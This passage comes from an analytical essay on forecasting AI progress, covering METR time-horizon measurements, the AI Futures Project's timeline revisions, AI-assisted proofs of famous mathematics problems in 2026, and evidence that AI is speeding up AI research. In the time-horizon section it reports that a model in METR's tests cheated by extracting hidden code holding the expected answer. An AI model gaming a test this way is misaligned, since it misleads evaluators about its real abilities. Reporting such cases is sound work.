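It defended the design itself. Forecasters may never agree on which scenario came true, but the institute can count their votes, which lets it score the answers and reward accuracy. Asking for both a personal probability and an expected vote share would have kept this advantage and avoided the confusion, but made the survey longer.

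Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, by 2030 AI does about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected less still had to choose one of the three scenarios, and might have judged "moderate" progress against that high starting point. A member of the LEAP team replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The 23% is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether experts later changed their minds, and the repeated question about AI's effect on society is better for that purpose.

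### The length of tasks that AI can do

LEAP's quickest test came from a measure called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, usually by paying people to try it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% success rate.

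One forecast of rapid progress on this measure proved too high in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled thinking that the 50% horizon could plausibly reach eight hours by August, when the post was written, because companies were greatly expanding one kind of training. OpenAI's new GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had still sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record.

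GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that a well-known forecast had this figure reaching four hours by the end of 2025, and couldn't see how a model eight times better than GPT-5 would appear in time. No such model did, and the longest 80% horizon was still about an hour and a half on 20 April 2026, when LEAP's eighth wave opened.

The panel's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and its superforecasters gave 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, more than seven times GPT-5's figure from nine months earlier. Someone who expected more slow results because of the slow one in August 2025 would have been badly wrong.

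The experts also seem to have expected progress to slow soon. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December would take a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run trend. But their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters. The 2030 date implies a doubling only about every three years after 2026. METR reports no sign that the exponential growth is slowing, so the experts needed some other reason to expect it. The apparent slowdown could also come from comparing medians from two separate questions, which aren't always consistent with each other.

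Even forecasters with good records and close knowledge of the measure underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between about 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March, Cotra already thought this forecast much too conservative, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a model properly.

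The problem got worse as models improved. In June, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In one task, for example, the model had extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The lower estimate is less than half of Cotra's 24 hours, while the higher one is more than ten times as long. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

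METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model by trial and error on programming tasks, where a computer can check the answer, but this is harder where success is a matter of opinion. A surprise on the time-horizon measure is thus better evidence about other checkable tasks than about AI's abilities in general.

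ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. That error would be larger than the gap between 1.5 and 3.1 hours, although it would affect both figures in much the same way.

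*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to show that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally difficult for models, so extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons was therefore less impressive than it looked, but the rise in 2026 was in a range where longer tasks are harder for models.

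### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project relied heavily on time horizons in its forecasts, and it revised its dates both earlier and later. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company by the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The commenter on GPT-5 had this forecast in mind. The scenario wasn't everyone's central estimate, and Lifland's median for a similar coding milestone was 2030.

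| Published | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full automation of coding, in the scenario | Start of 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder, Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo's median | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, all the forecasters | Probably 2027 |

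An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The standard for a Superhuman AI Researcher is higher. A company that had one would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened, and estimated in February that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, coding would be automated in late 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. They later raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

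The dates then moved earlier, for several reasons that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR had revised its measurements, new models had done well, and Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lowering the requirement was a judgment about what the measurements meant, and another forecaster could have seen the same model and left it at three years.

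In August the group tried to depend less on such judgments. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding. They assume that the excess over normal speed, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making coders twice as fast, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would bring an uplift of about 20. On those figures, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

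The forecast date depends strongly on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions, an uplift of 1.2 gives spring 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027. The group found that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates, but acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen assumptions that confirmed its existing views.

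The largest recent change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which they called very unexpected. The 2027 scenario reaches that level five months later. They all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, had given only an even chance of one before 2029.

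This is a big revision to base on one estimate. METR had said that it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and said its modeling might contain errors, though it thought they were unlikely to change the main conclusion.

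All three revisions in 2026 brought the dates forward, which is a sign of underreaction under Nordhaus's test. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The earlier record also shows why extrapolating from revisions is risky. At the start of 2026, someone who saw that AI was behind the scenario's schedule and expected the group's dates to keep moving later would have been wrong by April.

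## Mathematics from 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that language models had memorized nearly every known fact but, as far as Patel knew, had not made a single discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes the remark and notes that many people were saying similar things at the time. By December 2026 AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and had settled several other problems that had been open for decades. The results came close together and most have exact dates, so mathematics is a good test of the narrow inference.

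| Date | Problem | What it asks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Six difficult problems for high-school students | Several models solved five |
| By late March 2026 | Erdős problems | Over a thousand questions collected from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős | AI had helped solve about 50 |
| 1 August 2026 | OpenAI's ten results | Various questions, such as whether finite permutations can approximate every group (a basic object in algebra) | Solutions or substantial progress on all ten |
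| 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | Can a smoothly flowing fluid reach infinite speed in a finite time? | Yes, under a smooth outside force |
| October 2026 | Local smoothing | How sharply can waves focus? | AI proved the 1991 conjecture |
| 20 November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Do the zeros of a certain function, which determine how the primes are spaced, all lie on one line, apart from some trivial ones? | Yes |
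| 2 December 2026 | Invariant subspace problem | Does every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space map some nontrivial closed subspace into itself? | No |

### From contest problems to famous ones

The Olympiad result shocked mathematicians, few of whom had expected AI to get so good so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Both groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament had also given it a low probability. But Olympiad problems have known answers, so doing well on them didn't show that AI could answer open questions. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that an Olympiad gold medal was still a good baseline for what to expect from the best models.

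AI's first successes with open questions were mostly on Erdős problems, many of them obscure. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reported that AI had solved around 50 Erdős problems by late March, some largely without human help. In April Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on these problems, listed the ten he considered most important. Soon afterwards AI resolved one of the ten, the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in a plane.

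The pace increased in the summer. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, lists refutations of a 30-year-old conjecture on 23 July and a 153-year-old one on 30 July, followed by OpenAI's announcement of ten results on 1 August. OpenAI obtained those results using an internal version of Astra, its next major model. By mid-August, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed by another such map.

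Navier–Stokes was the first Millennium Prize problem solved by AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. Until 2026, only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million (Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026)). Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise.

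On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one of the most striking results, a "quasi-Riemann" theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which are known to lie in a vertical strip, all lie on the strip's center line. Earlier work had ruled out zeros in only a sliver of the strip's outer quarter, and the new theorem ruled them out in the whole quarter.

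Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which implies two other central conjectures of analysis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its computer-checked version to the next day.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the Riemann proof on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes, with no outside force. The invariant subspace problem followed twelve days later, in a five-page paper by Claude (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, December 2026).

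### What forecasters had expected

In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. If the 20% is spread evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2030, only about four percentage points fall before September 2026. The figure would be lower if the experts expected AI to improve during that time. If the Navier–Stokes result counts, it was therefore a clear surprise. The Clay Institute said in September that the problem appeared to have been solved, but that it would take its time to evaluate the solution.

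Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a stricter question because it requires an AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of an answer before 2030, but only 17 people had made forecasts. A proof can arrive long before it meets these terms, so the question could stay open for some time after September 2026 even if the forecasters were wrong about what AI could do.

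The Riemann hypothesis has the best record of how forecasts changed. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Metaculus users expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and in 2035 just before the announcement. The forecast had moved at least five years closer during a summer and autumn of remarkable results, but it was still about nine years too late. By Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test, this is a sign of underreaction. Part of the delay probably came from users who had not updated their forecasts, and Mowshowitz assumes that forecasters' real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

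A median of 2035 does not rule out an early proof. If the yearly chance were constant, a nine-year median would give about 7% for the next year and 0.8% for the next 40 days. When asked whether an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was failing to treat the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about such an unusual feat when it may already have happened.

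Mathematicians were also surprised repeatedly. OpenAI released its 372 results a month after the Navier–Stokes result and two months after the ten August results. Yet in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that the quasi-Riemann theorem had seemed "complete science fiction". The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that no one had imagined proving it without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the full hypothesis came six and a half weeks later, when forecasters still expected it in 2035.

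These reactions are weaker evidence than a recorded probability, and few problems have their own forecasts. The results on local smoothing and the invariant subspace problem were remarkable, but without an earlier forecast it is unclear how surprising they were by the definition used here. By December, a well-informed forecaster should have expected AI to solve some famous problem within weeks, even without knowing which one.

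### The P versus NP market

After the Riemann proof, traders became more confident that P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, would be resolved soon. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz quotes Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and technology, who noted that prices on real-money markets implied more than a 50% chance of an answer before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier.

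Going from 5% to 50% moves the odds from 1:19 to 1:1. The Riemann proof would justify that only if it was 19 times as likely in a world where someone resolves P versus NP before 2028 as in one where nobody does. That ratio seems too high, because AI had already been solving major problems for months and could have proved the Riemann hypothesis in either world. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but also thinks the earlier price was too low. If the right starting point was 10%, a rise to 50% would require a ratio of only nine.

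The market also gave a 16% chance of a verified answer within about 37 days, which Mowshowitz considers too high, while its odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 seemed too low. Traders had apparently raised the odds for the near dates without working out what this implied for the later ones. So forecasters underreacted on one problem while traders overreacted on another, within the same few weeks and in response to some of the same news.

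In August, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki made an even bolder extrapolation, predicting that AI would have solved "say 99%" of current mathematical questions by the end of 2026. In October, OpenAI's model produced results on fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried. Naskręcki was right to expect many more results, but his figure will almost certainly prove too high.

### Counting solved problems

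djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the acceleration. The method was to rank open problems by how often papers mention them and then to find out when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four, and the total from 1992 to 2025 was less than 32. The recent rate was therefore at least 70 times the average over those 34 years.

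Ranking problems by mentions is better than collecting impressive results, because most of these problems were famous long before AI could solve them. The ranking could still favor solved problems if it counts papers about the AI solutions. But that would hardly explain a 70-fold increase, since people also write papers about human solutions.

In August METR had concluded more cautiously that discovery in mathematics had accelerated somewhat but was hard to measure. It used five existing lists of problems, including the Millennium problems and 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green, and found three problems that people had solved with AI in 2026 (one of the three was half of a problem on Green's list). METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

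Mathematicians resolved 13 of the problems on Green's list between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. By mid-August 2026 there were three more resolutions, though one covered only half a problem and one was not credited to AI. At the earlier rate, the chance of at least three in seven and a half months would be about 11%, so the increase could have been luck.

The two counts cover different periods and subjects, so they do not really conflict. METR's note came out before the Navier–Stokes, local smoothing and Riemann results. It listed six of the seven Millennium problems as unsolved, which was out of date within a month. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, METR found that no solutions were credited to AI and that problems were being solved more slowly than in earlier years.

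Other measures, such as paper counts, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint site rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. People were writing more papers, perhaps with AI's help, but they were not necessarily discovering twice as much.

A count of solved Erdős problems can mislead. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's site, but some had been solved years earlier and nobody had noticed (Quanta Magazine (2026)). Finding an old solution is useful, but it doesn't show that an AI can produce a new one. METR dated the solutions by the year of the papers that Bloom cites, although Bloom had warned against this. Its graph shows a rise in 2024 that METR can't explain and a further rise in 2026, when solutions credited to AI became common.

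### Why the results came together

Many of the results had the same cause. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI attributes its October release to an internal frontier model and links that phrase to its page on Navier–Stokes. If both used the same model, one advance in training produced a Millennium Prize solution and hundreds of other results. The progress also extended beyond OpenAI. Dahlgren reports that researchers obtained solutions to the same problem about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) from models by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

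A single model can work on very different problems because it can draw on techniques from all of mathematics. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a favorite trick and two papers that use it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A human specialist might never have worked on both problems.

Attempts were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT Pro, which they very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, less than the estimate for Navier–Stokes alone. The quasi-Riemann theorem cost more because it came from a more intensive procedure.

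Automatic checking removed another delay. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and several teams spent years checking it. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the statement and the reasoning were correct. A computer could check the proof even though nobody had yet explained the ideas behind it. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that Lean can't check whether someone has translated the problem into code correctly. But a person has to check only the statement, which is nine lines long for the quasi-Riemann theorem, rather than millions of lines.

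Some results also led directly to others. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, so Anthropic's biggest success built on OpenAI's work. Navier–Stokes may be another case. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

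In the earlier example of a fast and a slow world, one surprise raised the probability of the fast world from 30% to 68%, and three independent surprises would raise it to 98%. But if the August, September and October results all came from one improvement in OpenAI's models, they are closer to one surprise than three, and most of the increase from 68% to 98% is unjustified.

The later results still show how widely the improvement applies. The October release covered most broad areas of mathematics, whereas the success on Navier–Stokes could have depended on a method suited to fluid equations. This breadth makes it more reasonable to expect further results in areas where AI has not yet done much. Counterexamples made up 21% of the October results, which is evidence against the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples, as the refuted conjectures of July might have suggested. In djbinder's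 top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### How many attempts failed

For most of these announcements, nobody outside the company knew how many problems the AI had tried. Willison (2026) noticed this on the day of OpenAI's August release, which gave a cost for the ten solutions but not the number of failures. Willison took the cost to be up to $2,000 per problem, but OpenAI's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, could mean $2,000 for all ten.

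The known and rumored success rates vary widely:

| Problems | Tried | Solved | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, June 2026 | 10 | 7 | Combines the results of four AI systems |
| OpenAI's August results | About 500, by rumor | 10 | Some of the ten were partial advances |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, around August 2026 | 50 | 3 | Mostly the less interesting problems |
| OpenAI's October results | About 4,000 | 372 | OpenAI describes 63% of these as full solutions |

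The First Proof figure comes from Johnson's Washington Post article *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, about 30 mathematicians who met at Harvard to grade AI's answers. The rumor about August became public through a mathematics blog, and theHigherGeometer (2026) worked out that it implied a success rate of about 2%. A separate guess in the newsletter Understanding AI was at most 1% to 5%. The FrontierMath figure comes from the same newsletter.

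If the rumor is right, the number of results rose from ten in August to 372 in October because OpenAI tried eight times as many problems and its success rate rose from 2% to about 9%, a factor of nearly five. The extra attempts would then account for more of the increase than the higher success rate. This comparison is rough because the problems may have differed in difficulty. Counting only full solutions, the October rate was about 6%. OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. By 10 October it had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

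Companies can also choose which successes to publicize. OpenAI described its August results as a selection, and the hundreds of October results include problems that few people had heard of. Epoch AI created its fixed set of open problems partly for this reason. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls successes like the unit distance result an "existence proof", meaning they show what AI can do but leave open other questions, such as how significant its typical results are.

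This objection is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that people could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier results came from famous problems that happened to suit it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign. The Clay Institute had put it and Navier–Stokes on a list of only seven problems 26 years before AI solved them. Choosing the problems afterwards can't explain two solutions from such a short list, however many attempts failed elsewhere.

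### The problems that remain open

In November, the Taiwanese news report *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) counted two and a half Millennium problems that AI had helped to solve. The half is the problem on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force that holds quarks together inside protons. OpenAI's models proved that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense. A five-person panel, chosen by OpenAI and led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, accepted the proof on 9 November, though its members admitted that they did not fully understand it. The rest of the problem, which is still open, is to determine whether the theory's lightest particle must have a mass above zero.

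P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture are also open. OpenAI has partial results on the last two. In October it announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture related to P versus NP, but the refutation does not resolve P versus NP. Critics regarded the outside force in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution as a loophole until Buckmaster and Alpöge found a solution without it. The Clay Institute has awarded no prize for this work, and its rules require at least two years between publication and an award.

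Progress on other well-known questions has been slow. The number of steps needed to multiply two large matrices, or tables of numbers, grows as a power of their size, and mathematicians have tried since 1969 to lower the best proved exponent. According to METR's August note, the exponent fell from 2.81 to 2.38 by 1990 and has fallen by only about 0.002 since 2010, and humans made every improvement. On 19 November, the day before the Riemann announcement, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly series on mathematics and AI, ran a headline about the current limits of AI in a search for curves of high rank.

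But failed attempts have been a poor guide to how long a problem will stay open. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that Astra had tried the Millennium problems without success before the August release, and OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes within about five weeks. On 12 August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Alpöge announced the proof of the hypothesis 100 days later.

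## From mathematics to AI research, late 2026

The mathematics results led some people to expect similar progress in AI research, which could then speed up progress in every other field. One of them was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had published an essay in June 2025 titled "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner". He recalls that in early 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. But on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

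This is a large revision. Under the earlier formula for linked milestones, halving the expected wait because of one very early advance implies a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.27 for the researchers surveyed in 2023. But Patel also had evidence from outside mathematics, so the two kinds of evidence need to be separated.

### The steps of the argument

Patel begins with how fast AI has improved at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems. By September 2026 they had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel accepts that progress has been uneven and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

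He then argues that AI research rewards the abilities AI already has. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, whether or not anyone can explain why they work. Patel thinks persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring areas are enough to find many such methods.

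His example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Many people already knew about its main ingredient, a technique called attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. The pieces were available, but a researcher in 2015 would have had to pick them out, without hindsight, from many ideas that led nowhere.

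The last two steps go from AI research to everything else. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He also expects their discoveries to apply widely, because learning methods usually do. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating images.

Patel's argument therefore supports the broad inference in a different way from AABoyles's tally of surprises. Mathematics and household robots need not be closely connected, as long as mathematics is a good guide to AI research and AI research then speeds up robotics. But every step has to hold, and if the forecaster gives each of three steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is only 51%.

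### Checking a proof and checking a training method

In both mathematics and AI research, a computer can check some results, and AI agents can make many attempts at once. But the checks take very different amounts of computation. A computer can verify a formal proof by following its steps, while testing a training method requires training a model with it. OpenAI's October attempts used little enough computation that the company could try thousands of problems. Far fewer attempts are possible if each one needs a large training run.

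A proof also stays correct, but a training method that helps a small model may not help a large one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) raises the possibility that much progress depends on methods that work only at large scale. In that case, even a very good automated researcher would have to wait for bigger computers.

The critic Cindy Wu makes a different objection, that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves.

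Patel is right that AI research has more usable measures than most fields. But a model's score for predicting text leaves out much of what makes it useful. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same score for predicting text, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. An automated researcher that worked only on prediction could have missed this advance. METR's November tests also support Wu, since the models' designs for new tests of AI were not useful.

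Wu also objected that AI progress depends on data, which may need experts from many fields. In reply, Patel cited *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), for which he and Han trained small models with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. According to Patel, most of the improvement in data came from filtering it better and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without knowing much about other subjects.

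The study supports this for the basic training of small models. Its largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, whereas the leading models had passed 10²⁴ by about 2023, 100,000 times as many. Its tests were also fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice. The data needed to teach a model surgery or plumbing could still depend on surgeons and plumbers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Some of Patel's evidence comes from AI companies and would count even if AI had made no progress in mathematics. The most detailed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimates mentioned earlier that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

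Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached its estimates. Between August and October, METR staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

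Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but outsiders can't examine most of its reasons. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

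The estimate was higher than some close observers had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

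Anthropic may have sped up for a simpler reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company may therefore have sped up once because of the same advance in training, which Anthropic made later. Epoch AI has found that reasoning models improve about two to three times as fast as other models, so this advance could be large enough to explain the speedup.

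METR partly agrees with this, because it thinks causes other than AI's help probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The explanations lead to different predictions. A single advance in training would leave Anthropic moving at its new, faster pace, but if AI does more and more of the research, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve.

Patel also cites figures for how much the companies use AI. The OpenAI researchers who use coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that the companies rely on AI much more than before, but they don't measure how much faster the companies make discoveries. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*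 says that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November, nine days after Patel's essay, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, then

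loss = average of −log p

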